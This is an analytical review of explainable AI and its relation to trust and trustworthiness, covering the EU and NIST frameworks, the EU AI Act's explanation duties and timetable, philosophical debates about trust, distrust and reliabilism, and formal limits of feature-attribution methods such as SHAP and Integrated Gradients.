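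Langer and colleagues drew on more than 100 publications to list 29 things that these groups want and XAI is supposed to help provide, including accuracy, autonomy, informed consent, legal compliance and scientific insight. The list has separate entries for trust and trustworthiness. They assign the first, which means calibrating appropriate trust in the system, to users and deployers. They assign the second, which means assessing and increasing the system's trustworthiness, to regulators.

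"Assess and increase" combines two different uses of explainability. A regulator who learns from an attribution that a loan model penalises certain postcodes has assessed the model's fairness but not increased it. Several other entries, including those for robustness, safety and privacy, also combine the two.

On this account, an explanation method satisfies people's wishes only indirectly. It provides information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the person gets what they wanted. The last two steps depend on context. An attribution might give a developer everything needed to find a bug but be no help to an applicant who doesn't know what the numbers mean. Whether a method serves trustworthiness may therefore be answerable only for a given person with a given purpose.

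Langer and colleagues also sorted the publications by the evidence they offered, and the results are sobering:

| Aim | No empirical investigation | Evidence of an effect | Mixed evidence | Inconclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 67 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Trustworthiness | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So by 2021, most of the papers in Langer and colleagues' collection that linked XAI to trust, and all of those that linked it to trustworthiness, had asserted the link without testing it. Langer and colleagues found the papers by searching for certain terms and call their list illustrative, so they may have missed other studies. When a paper didn't specify who wants what, they used common sense to decide. The list is therefore better evidence of what researchers believe people want than of what people such as loan applicants would ask for.

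### The official lists

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. Longo and colleagues give its seven requirements as:

- human agency and oversight
- safety and technical robustness
- privacy and the proper handling of data
- explainability and transparency
- fairness, non-discrimination and diversity
- the well-being of society and the environment
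- accountability

They think XAI could help with most of these, although researchers usually connect it with only transparency and explainability.

An American list, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), also has seven items. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and the text is a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. It calls the items characteristics of trustworthy AI:

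- valid and reliable (the system does its intended job, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions)
- safe (it does not endanger people, property or the environment)
- secure and resilient (it withstands attacks and unexpected changes)
- accountable and transparent (people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs)
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
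- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, and the framework's diagram shows them as the base on which the other items stand. It shows accountability and transparency as a vertical bar beside the rest because they relate to all of them. The diagram resembles Baker and Xiang's, except that the foundation is whether the system works. The loan model that gives everyone a score of 0.50 would therefore fail at NIST's first step, because it doesn't work.

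NIST wants transparency because it is hard to find out whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair, though a transparent system is not necessarily any of these. On this view, transparency is mainly a way to check the other characteristics, which is close to the weaker version of Baker and Xiang's claim.

NIST and the four-part proposal by Paterakis and colleagues use "explainability" and "interpretability" in nearly opposite ways. For NIST, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, and interpretability concerns why it made it and what the output means to the user. The proposal associates interpretability with "how" and explainability with "why". If a bank's contract requires "explainability" from a software company, the company could follow NIST's definition and describe the model's mechanism, when the bank expected reasons for each refused application.

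Explainability gets a fuller treatment in an earlier NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The principles are:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
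- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it. The next two principles set those standards and roughly match interpretability and completeness in the four-part proposal. Phillips and colleagues point out that these two principles can conflict. For example, a neuroscience professor might describe a new finding in full to a colleague but only outline it to an undergraduate, because the outline is easier to understand even though it leaves things out.

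The knowledge limits principle has no real counterpart among the eight smaller properties. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird instead of naming the nearest species. Likewise, a loan model that learned only from salaried workers should decline to score a self-employed applicant. Of the principles, this one most directly helps a loan officer decide when to follow the model, although it is arguably a rule about when a system should act, not about explanation.

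Phillips and colleagues open with a story about one of their fathers, who had cancer and trusted his treatment because his oncologist explained it in a way he could understand. The story shows how an explanation can produce trust. But although the oncologist's bedside manner "won over the father", an incompetent doctor with the same manner might have done so too. The principle of explanation accuracy doesn't prevent such misplaced trust because, as Phillips and colleagues stress, the accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation can accurately describe how someone reached a wrong conclusion.

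They also accept that some AI systems may not need explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the four-part proposal, in which explainability is a prerequisite for trustworthiness.

| Property | Four-part proposal | EU guidelines | NIST framework | NIST's four principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | One of four dimensions | Shares a requirement with transparency | Shares a characteristic with interpretability | The subject of all four |
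| Robustness | Part of stability | Shares a requirement with safety | Part of "valid and reliable" | Outside their scope |
| Fairness | Required for responsibility | Shares a requirement with diversity and non-discrimination | A characteristic | Outside their scope |
| Accountability | Increases responsibility | A requirement | Shares a characteristic with transparency | Outside their scope |
| Human oversight | Absent | Shares a requirement with human agency | No characteristic of its own; human intervention comes up under reliability and safety | Outside their scope |

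The four-part proposal leaves out safety, effects on society and the environment, and human oversight, as well as accuracy, privacy and security. The absence of oversight is surprising because one of the proposal's dimensions is called human-centredness. The nearest property, interactivity, covers conversation with the system but not control over it. For example, loan software could answer every question a loan officer asks even if the bank forbids the officer to overrule it. Elsewhere in the paper, Paterakis and colleagues want AI to support human decisions instead of replacing them, but they treat this as a quality of explanations.

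The proposal adds reproducibility, interactivity and holisticness, none of which is a heading in the official lists. Reproducibility resembles NIST's reliability but is a weaker requirement, since a model that consistently makes the same mistake is still reproducible. Holisticness is not entirely new, because Phillips and colleagues already allow an explanation to cover a system's "process", which includes its design and the data behind it.

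### What agreement on a list can show

The lists overlap a good deal, which is better evidence that people have agreed on a vocabulary than that these properties make AI trustworthy. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency developed the framework by consensus, with workshops and several drafts for public comment. That process can establish which words a wide range of organisations will accept. This is useful because a bank, its software supplier and a regulator can then mean the same thing by "robustness".

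But a committee may include a property because systems that lack it tend to fail, because the public cares about it, or because an existing law requires it. Only the first reason is a claim about cause and effect, and testing it would mean comparing systems. A vote also can't establish that a property such as fairness is part of what it means to deserve trust. That is a philosophical question, and someone could hold that an unfair but accurate loan model deserves a bank's trust but not an applicant's.

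The lists also borrow from one another, so they are not independent evidence. NIST takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness from a 2022 technical specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Longo and colleagues point to a report from the University of California, Berkeley, that ties 150 properties to NIST's seven characteristics. A longer list can help an organisation check its work, but it doesn't show that the original seven were the right ones.

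NIST calls trustworthiness a social concept and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It says the characteristics on its list rarely all apply in the same setting, and warns that dealing with them one at a time won't make a system trustworthy, because they often conflict.

The list could also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the voluntary framework. According to a notice added later to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current text on fairness mentions "equality and equity", so its wording may well change, even if fairness stays on the list. In April 2026, NIST also released a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, such as power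 and water systems.

### Explanation duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives some of this vocabulary legal force. It distinguishes the provider of a system, such as the company that develops loan-scoring software, from the deployer, such as the bank that uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and recruiting staff.

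Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements. These requirements are closer to appropriate reliance than to trust. For example, a loan officer who learns from the instructions that a model is inaccurate for self-employed applicants might use it more appropriately because they trust it less.

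Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can ask a deployer for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that this duty falls on the deployer, so a bank couldn't send a refused applicant to the software company. The guide adds that the right excludes safety components in critical infrastructure. It also contrasts Article 86, which applies even if a human took the final decision, with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions made solely by automated means.

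Neither article settles how faithful an explanation must be to the model's calculations. A bank could tell the applicant that the score weighed heavily in the refusal and that the main reasons were low income and high debt. If those reasons came from a post-hoc approximation of the model, they could be wrong, and a court might have to decide whether such an explanation is good enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The dates below come from *Article 113*, a copy of the amended article on timing published by the compliance company Holistic AI, and from the law firm Reed Smith's account of the August duties.

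| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of certain AI uses, such as deepfakes and emotion recognition (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, on the wording of Article 113 |
| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
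| Transparency to deployers (Article 13) for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The transparency duties that clearly apply in December 2026 mostly require telling people that AI is involved. They don't require anyone to explain why a system reached a decision.

Article 86 should apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable doesn't name it among the postponed parts. But the right to an explanation depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. The provider's duty to give the bank the information it would need for a good explanation doesn't apply until then either. An applicant who asked for an explanation today might therefore have a legal right to one but struggle to enforce it.

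One official reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. International standards already supply many definitions, including the ones NIST borrowed, but defining robustness doesn't set how robust a model has to be. The European standards are meant to give providers of high-risk systems technical solutions for complying with the Act, but the law firm Cobalt reports that these standards and the Commission's guidelines are still in development. For now, a company that sells loan-scoring software has no agreed European test of whether a bank can interpret the scores well enough.

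## Philosophical arguments about whether explanation should aim at trust

Most of the surveys and official lists assume that people should trust an AI system if it deserves trust. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton asked what trust in a model could mean. If it means confidence that the model performs well, sufficient accuracy is enough to justify it, and an explanation would add nothing. If it means feeling at ease with a model one understands, explanations may well produce that feeling, but it's unclear why the feeling would be useful.

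Lipton considers two other meanings of trust that make explanations more relevant. One is confidence that the model will do what people want, which may differ from what its developers trained it to do. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately, but not to correct for racial bias in its data. The other is comfort with handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a loan officer and a model are each right about 90 applicants in 100. If both are wrong about the same ten, the lender loses no accuracy by leaving the decisions to the model, but if the officer would have been right about the ten that the model got wrong, the lender should keep the officer involved.

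Nobody can accept or reject the claim that explanation should aim at trust until someone specifies what people are supposed to trust the model to do.

### Trust as belief in a contract

Jacovi and Miller, with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg, make that specification part of their definition. They hold that trust in an AI model always concerns a "contract", a stated or implied commitment about how the model will behave. One contract could be to predict repayment correctly, and another could be not to discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does.

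On this account, a model is trustworthy only with respect to a particular contract. The loan model could satisfy the contract about accuracy and violate the one about race. Jacovi and colleagues suggest using the EU guidelines as a source of contracts and point out that different contracts need different explanations and tests. They also argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because those people are not vulnerable to the model's mistakes.

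Jacovi and colleagues use a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, to show what an explanation can add. Suppose a lender has 100 salaried and 100 self-employed applicants, and the model is right about 90 of the salaried but only 10 of the self-employed. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite for the self-employed, which gives 180 correct decisions out of 200. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is really trust that the user can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and that the explanation has made the AI more trustworthy.

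Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, dispute the second conclusion because the model makes the same predictions as before. At best, the explanation has made the officer's use of the model more reliable. This seems right, and it matters for whether explanations can make a model trustworthy or only its use.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Warranted trust can arise in two ways. One is intrinsic trust, which comes from the model's reasoning. The person has to understand how the model really reaches its decisions, and that process has to match their prior idea of good reasoning. A loan applicant who knows nothing about lending could follow every branch of a small decision tree and still gain no intrinsic trust, because they have no prior idea of how lending decisions should be made.

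Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, just as people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, test-set results or the model's performance in use. Extrinsic trust is therefore trust in the evaluation, and it is justified only to the extent that the evaluated cases resemble later ones.

Both sources can mislead. A model that penalises certain postcodes would reassure an officer who thinks that people from those postcodes are unreliable. Jacovi and colleagues count a prior belief as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract, but the officer may not know which beliefs do. Ferrario and Loi add that a causal link doesn't guarantee the right amount of trust. An officer's trust might rise whenever the model improves and fall whenever it gets worse, yet be much too high throughout.

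### Why trustworthiness might come before trust

Kästner and colleagues define trustworthiness in relation to a person as well as a context. For a system to be trustworthy to someone in a given context, two conditions must both hold, and together they are enough:

- (a) The system works properly in that context.
- (b) If the person came to believe that it works properly, the belief would be justified.

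"Works properly" is deliberately vague. For example, a hiring system has to be fair to count as working properly, even if nobody wrote fairness into its requirements. The "if" in (b) means the person doesn't need to hold the belief, so a system can be trustworthy to someone who distrusts it.

They think designers should ideally aim for both trustworthiness and trust, but they give three arguments for putting trustworthiness first.

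The practical argument for aiming at trustworthiness rather than trust is that designers have more control over it. They can make the system work and supply evidence that it does, whereas trust also depends on people's past experiences, general attitudes and friends. This is good advice for an engineer but less convincing for a company, which controls its own marketing and might find it cheaper to advertise a model than to repair it.

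The moral argument is that people will either stop trusting an untrustworthy system or go on trusting it by mistake, and the mistake can be devastating. A trustworthy system will usually have better consequences even if nobody trusts it. For example, a racist tool for assessing defendants is more likely to cause harm than a fair one, whatever the judge thinks of it. The argument is strongest where people have to use the system whether they trust it or not. An excellent model for assessing loans does no good if loan officers are free to ignore it and all of them do.

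The sustainability argument is that trust in a bad system tends to collapse when the system fails, while a good system earns more trust over time. This assumes that people notice the failures. A lender finds out which borrowers default but rarely which rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model could reject creditworthy applicants for years without losing the lender's trust.

### Justification without more trust

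Kästner and colleagues think accurate explanations help with condition (b), because understanding a system gives a person a reason to believe that it works properly. They also list three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust, and each can arise in the loan example:

- The officer already trusts the model completely. The attribution for the applicant who scored 0.20 can't raise that trust, but it gives the officer a reason for it beyond habit.
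- The attribution reveals that the applicant's postcode did most of the damage. Trust falls, and rightly so if the model is treating people unfairly, because condition (a) fails and no explanation can make up for that.
- The applicant can't make sense of the numbers, so neither their trust nor their justification changes.

Only the first of these cases involves justification without more trust, and the justification is weak. The attribution shows that income contributed −0.20 and debt −0.15, and both are relevant facts about a borrower. It doesn't show whether people with that income and debt actually default. An officer who had read hundreds of attributions would have a better reason to believe the model works properly, but repayment records would probably give them an even better one. On this definition, an explanation is only one way of making a system trustworthy to someone.

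False explanations also pose a problem. Kästner and colleagues use an "internalist" notion of justification, which roughly means that a belief is justified by reasons the person has access to. Suppose the loan model works properly, but the software displays plausible attributions that have nothing to do with it. The officer can't tell, and so seems just as justified as if the attributions were accurate. The system then appears to meet both conditions, partly because of false attributions. Jacovi and colleagues' causal test handles this case better. Because the attributions would look equally plausible if the model got worse, the test classifies the trust they produce as unwarranted.

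### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

If a track record, such as loan repayments, can justify trust in an algorithm, perhaps explanations are unnecessary. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) discusses the most developed version of this argument, called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if the algorithm reliably produces good ones, even if nobody can see how. Durán helped develop the theory, so the paper is not a neutral survey, although it does set out objections.

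The theory looks for evidence of reliability in three places:

- **Technical performance:** how developers handled the data, validated the system and measured its errors.
- **Scientific practice:** how the system draws on accepted theories and findings.
- **Social acceptance:** whether the outputs survive debate and independent testing.

Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the BenevolentAI team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. Scientists tested and corrected the suggestion without looking inside the model.

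Durán and Pozzi also raise two objections to relying on transparency. First, using a simpler model to explain the black box starts a regress, because people need a reason to think that the simpler model is accurate, and explaining it with another model raises the same question. Second, seeing how a system reached an output doesn't show that the output is correct. They cite a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. Someone could work out which facial features it used and still have no understanding of crime and no good reason to believe the result.

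One can stop the regress by comparing the explanation with the black box on many inputs. But that means trusting the explanation because of its record, which is what reliabilists recommend doing with the black box itself.

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability is necessary only for kinds of trust that are inappropriate for AI. Ning Fan replies that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends Baron's view that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have enough good evidence from other cases. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) suggests that people may need trust because explanation is difficult. If Baron, Robertson or this last paper is right, Paterakis and colleagues go too far in writing that trustworthiness first needs explainability.

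The best reply is that a model with a good record may not do as well in new conditions. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This was correct for the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less of it, and the prediction would stop being true. The model's test score did not reveal this problem, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have been suspicious at once.

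Credit scores have a similar weakness. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. This raises their score but makes them no more able to repay a loan. A model that worked well before people learned this trick could work badly afterwards.

A reliabilist can answer that a record from different conditions was never good evidence, and that developers should keep measuring performance after release. This is reasonable, but with the pneumonia model, developers might have discovered the mistake only after it harmed patients. The strongest case for explanations is that they can sometimes warn of a failure before it happens. However, this works only if the reader knows enough to recognise the warning. A doctor who didn't know about the extra treatment might have taken the asthma result for a medical discovery.

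Durán and Pozzi raise two more difficulties for reliabilism. The first is that a medical system that is nearly always right still counts as reliable after it tells a cancer patient that they are healthy, but it's unclear whether doctors may keep depending on it as before. The second, which they call the "tyranny of the few", is that when only a few indicators of reliability are available, each has too much influence. For example, a lender that has only last year's accuracy figure will judge its model by that figure, however much the economy has changed.

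Explanations could be one more indicator, but reliabilists have not been clear about this. Ferrario and Loi point out that an earlier paper by Durán and Karin Jongsma describes transparency both as not always necessary and as necessary but insufficient.

### When explanations contribute to trust

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something without monitoring it, or with little monitoring. The best kind also involves a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief has to be the reason for the reduced monitoring. They describe four doctors who use the same medical AI:

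| | Monitors the AI little | Monitors the AI closely |
|---|---|---|
| Has a justified belief that it is trustworthy | A trained doctor who knows its error patterns: full trust | A careful doctor who thinks it works well only under supervision: belief without full trust |
| Has no such belief | An enthusiast impressed by colleagues' praise or an easy interface: unjustified trust | A new arrival who has never used it: little or no trust |

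On this account, explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and so leads people to monitor the system less. Ferrario and Loi think it does neither for the user. An explanation of an output doesn't measure how reliable the system is. Its main use is to help a user, such as a doctor, examine a suspicious output, which is a form of monitoring. A loan officer who reads every attribution to look for mistakes is therefore not trusting the model, even if the attributions are useful. If developers used explanations earlier to fix the model, the repaired model's reliability, rather than the explanations, justifies any trust the officer has in it.

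Unlike the users of an AI system, the public has to trust the user and the system together. A patient may depend on a doctor who uses an AI, for example, or an applicant on an officer who uses a model. Explanations can make the pair more reliable by helping the human catch the machine's errors. In this sense, people can trust the AI only if they trust its users not to rely on it completely.

This is a neat account of who benefits from explanations, but it depends heavily on its definition of trust. A manager can occasionally check an experienced colleague's files and still trust that colleague. Durán and Pozzi make the opposite objection, that people can also rely on things without constantly monitoring them, so the absence of monitoring doesn't distinguish trust from mere reliance. There is also a tension in the table, because the trained doctor came to a justified belief partly by discussing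 the AI's internal logic with its engineers, which looks like explanation contributing to a user's trust. Perhaps explanations matter more while people are learning to use a system than they do afterwards.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, also distinguishes the people who make decisions from those who receive them. In Cheon's account, explanations serve the recipients' warranted trust and the decision-makers' autonomy. For the loan, the applicant would need grounds for trusting the decision and the officer would need enough information to think for themselves, and one explanation might not provide both.

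### Distrust as a proper aim

Sometimes an explanation should make people trust a system less. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want users to have warranted distrust of a model wherever it can't fulfill a contract, meaning a specific behavior that users expect of it. A loan officer who distrusts a credit model's scores for self-employed applicants can still use its scores for salaried ones, so a bank can benefit from a flawed model as long as its staff know the flaw.

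Explanations can help people recognise both correct and wrong outputs, but researchers who write in general terms about trust usually have only the first use in mind. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that XAI research has neglected the second. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) makes the same distinction.

Peters and Visser also propose that trust and distrust are separate attitudes rather than opposite ends of one scale. More trust can stop people from ignoring a useful system. To avoid following bad advice, people need to find particular reasons not to rely on the system, and being less willing to rely on it in general isn't enough. Peters and Visser therefore want users to have both enough trust and "healthy" distrust.

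Their practical advice seems right whether or not their psychological claims are correct. An officer who is less confident in the model overall will reject some good scores along with the bad ones, while an officer who knows that the model is less reliable for applicants with irregular incomes can check those applications. But one could also describe the second officer as having high trust in one contract and low trust in another, with trust in each measured on a single scale.

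The opposite danger is that people will trust a system that doesn't deserve it. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) call this a new "dark pattern", meaning a design that tricks users into acting against their own goals. They complain that XAI concentrates on getting users to trust systems instead of making them trustworthy. Marketing, a pleasant interface and the apparent confidence of experts can all lead people to trust a bad system. An explanation can too, because people often accept weak ones that merely have the right form.

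A serious objection to making trust the goal without further conditions is that a company selling loan software may find a soothing explanation more profitable than an accurate one. Jacovi and colleagues assume that XAI researchers mean warranted trust, but they concede that some organisations may not care whether trust is warranted unless regulation makes them.

### The case against calibrating trust with explanations

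Even the more careful aim of calibrating trust has critics. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by nearly fifty researchers, attribute five false assumptions to the field:

- Explanations of the algorithm are always necessary for trust, or always help it.
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people.
- People and AI both acquire knowledge largely by computing over data.
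- AI systems can form reliable knowledge without continuing human involvement.
- Explanations calibrate users' trust.

Afroogh and colleagues argue against the assumption that explanations calibrate trust by default. They say people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content, and they cite experiments in which explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. These results count against the assumption, but they don't show that no explanation could calibrate trust. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations sometimes alert users to a system's limitations.

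Their more ambitious, conceptual argument is that an explanation that describes a complex model faithfully will be too complicated for most users, while one that users can understand will leave out or distort too much. They also offer a formal version, in which M₁ is the black box and M₂ is the simpler model that explains it. If M₂ is complete and faithful, M₁ has become interpretable and explainable AI is no longer needed. If it isn't, the relationship between M₂ and M₁ is unclear, so someone needs M₃ to explain that relationship, then M₄, and so on without end.

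Neither half of the formal argument is convincing. Making a black box interpretable would be a success for XAI, even if it left some researchers with less to do. And an imperfect explanation doesn't need a further explanation if people can measure how and where it goes wrong. A road map leaves out nearly everything about a landscape, but drivers can check whether it gets them to the right town without a second map that explains the first. The informal dilemma is harder to dismiss, because a loan officer often can't tell whether the details an explanation omits matter for a particular applicant.

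Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts verify and certify the outputs of AI systems. They draw an analogy with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The analogy supports the reliability argument, but it is weaker for systems that people can learn to fool. Loan applicants, for example, can learn how to fool a credit model, so its certificate might need frequent renewal.

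They also recommend interrupting users with questions such as "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" This is a good idea, but an officer needs information to answer the question, and an explanation of the score is one obvious source.

The paper criticizes only post-hoc explanations of complex models that are given to users to win or calibrate their trust, which is a narrower target than its title suggests. It doesn't oppose interpretable models, and it accepts that explanation tools help developers find bugs. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would still be a good example of LIME's usefulness, since finding that flaw didn't depend on calibrating any user's trust.

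### Whether people can trust machines at all

Some philosophers think that talk of trusting AI rests on a mistake. Durán and Pozzi describe trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. By "reliance" they mean expecting something to perform well, not just using it. People rely on a lamp to light up, but they don't expect loyalty from it, and it would be odd for them to feel betrayed when the bulb fails.

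The best argument that people can rely on AI but not trust it is that an AI system can't owe anyone anything or deserve blame. Trusting someone to do something means believing they ought to do it and blaming them if they don't. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* argues that it makes no sense to accuse current AI of betrayal because it is not conscious. Mark Ryan, a critic whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it. Joanna Bryson raises the practical worry that companies could escape responsibility by blaming their software.

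On the other side, some philosophers attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems. *Contextual Trust* (2023) distinguishes trust from reliance but holds that people can still trust computer systems. Philip Nickel's defence of trust in AI is probably the most persuasive, because it doesn't require the machine to have motives or duties. Suppose a doctor lets an AI estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The doctor gives it some authority and expects it to work as it should. This expectation is more than a prediction, because something has gone wrong if the system falls short. The people who built the system are obliged to make it work.

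Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel's doctor may be trusting the developers rather than the AI. Margit Sutrop accepts this and holds that trust in AI is always trust in the people and institutions behind it. But developers can't always foresee what a system that learns from data will do, so it isn't obvious that they have betrayed anyone when it goes wrong.

Replacing "trustworthy" with "reliable" makes little difference to most of the arguments about explanation. One can still ask whether an attribution gives the officer good grounds for relying on the model, instead of good grounds for trusting it. But "reliable" leaves out the moral part of "trustworthy". Durán and Pozzi say that a judge should not imprison someone because of the shape of their nose, even if the network that classified the face was right 95% of the time. If a model can't be responsible for fairness, the lender or court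 that uses it has to be.

*Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) recommends making the social and technical setting around AI worthy of trust, not only the machine. An explanation for an applicant deciding whether to trust a refusal would then need to cover who tested the model, whether the officer can overrule it and who will put things right if it is wrong, none of which an attribution includes.

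## Computer tests of completeness, robustness and reproducibility

Researchers can test three of the eight smaller properties in the four-part proposal on a computer, without asking for anyone's opinion: completeness, robustness and reproducibility. Completeness concerns the explanation. Paterakis and colleagues define robustness and reproducibility for an AI "system" without specifying whether they mean the model or its explanation. The distinction matters because a stable model can have an unstable explanation.

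### Stable models and stable explanations

*A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) reviews 380 papers. Some are about whether a model keeps performing well when accidents or attackers change its inputs. A separate group is about whether explanation methods withstand the same kinds of change.

Suppose a lender rounds an applicant's income to the nearest hundred pounds. If the score stays at 0.20 but the main reason for it switches from income to debt, the explanation is unstable even though the model is stable. If the score jumps to 0.60, the model is unstable, and the explanation should change too, because the reasons for a score below the average can't also be the reasons for one above it. A test that only rewards explanations for staying the same would wrongly penalise the explanation for changing in this second case.

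### Two meanings of completeness

The proposal defines completeness as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour, a definition taken from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Under that paper's practical standard, an explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. Because it is difficult to make an explanation both complete and easy to understand, Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method by the whole range of explanations it can give, from the simplest to the most detailed. They also call it unethical to simplify an explanation to increase trust if users can't understand the limitations of the simplified version.

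Feature attributions can also be "complete" in a formal sense, defined in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The contributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline, which is the input or set of inputs used for comparison. The loan applicant's attribution meets this requirement, since −0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = −0.30, the gap between the applicant's score and the average.

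The rule is a useful check on the arithmetic, but an inaccurate explanation can still pass it. A program that gave each feature an equal share of the gap (−0.10 each in this example) would pass for every applicant and every model without examining how the model works.

Methods that pass the check can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs, min(x₁, x₂). The output rises from 0 at the baseline (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0) to 1 at the input (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3).

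- Their own method, Integrated Gradients, moves both inputs in a straight line from the baseline to their final values and records which input the output responds to along the way. The first input is always the smaller, so it gets a contribution of 1 and the second gets 0.
- The method behind SHAP changes one input at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input changes second gets all the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Each therefore gets ½.

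Both sets of contributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other seems somewhat subjective.

### Why contributions that add up can still mislead

A loan applicant would probably like to know whether earning a little more would improve their chances. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't be relied on to answer questions like this.

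For example, suppose the loan model adds up a separate amount for each feature. SHAP's contribution for income is then the amount for this applicant's income minus the average amount for all applicants, here −0.20. Two models could agree on both amounts, and so give income the same contribution, even if earning £1,000 more would raise this applicant's score in one model and lower it in the other. An applicant who took the −0.20 as advice to earn more would be wrong about one of the models.

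The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete in the formal sense and also "linear", which means that when a model just adds up separate amounts, the method treats each feature on its own. For any such method, any contribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Now suppose someone uses the contribution to decide whether a model has behaviour A or behaviour B. Call the chance of correctly answering A the specificity and the chance of correctly answering B the sensitivity, each for the least favourable model. Then:

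specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof assumes that the possible models include fairly flexible ones, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be a weighted sum. It also concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for one very simple family of curves, the contribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one on credit applications) and three of images.

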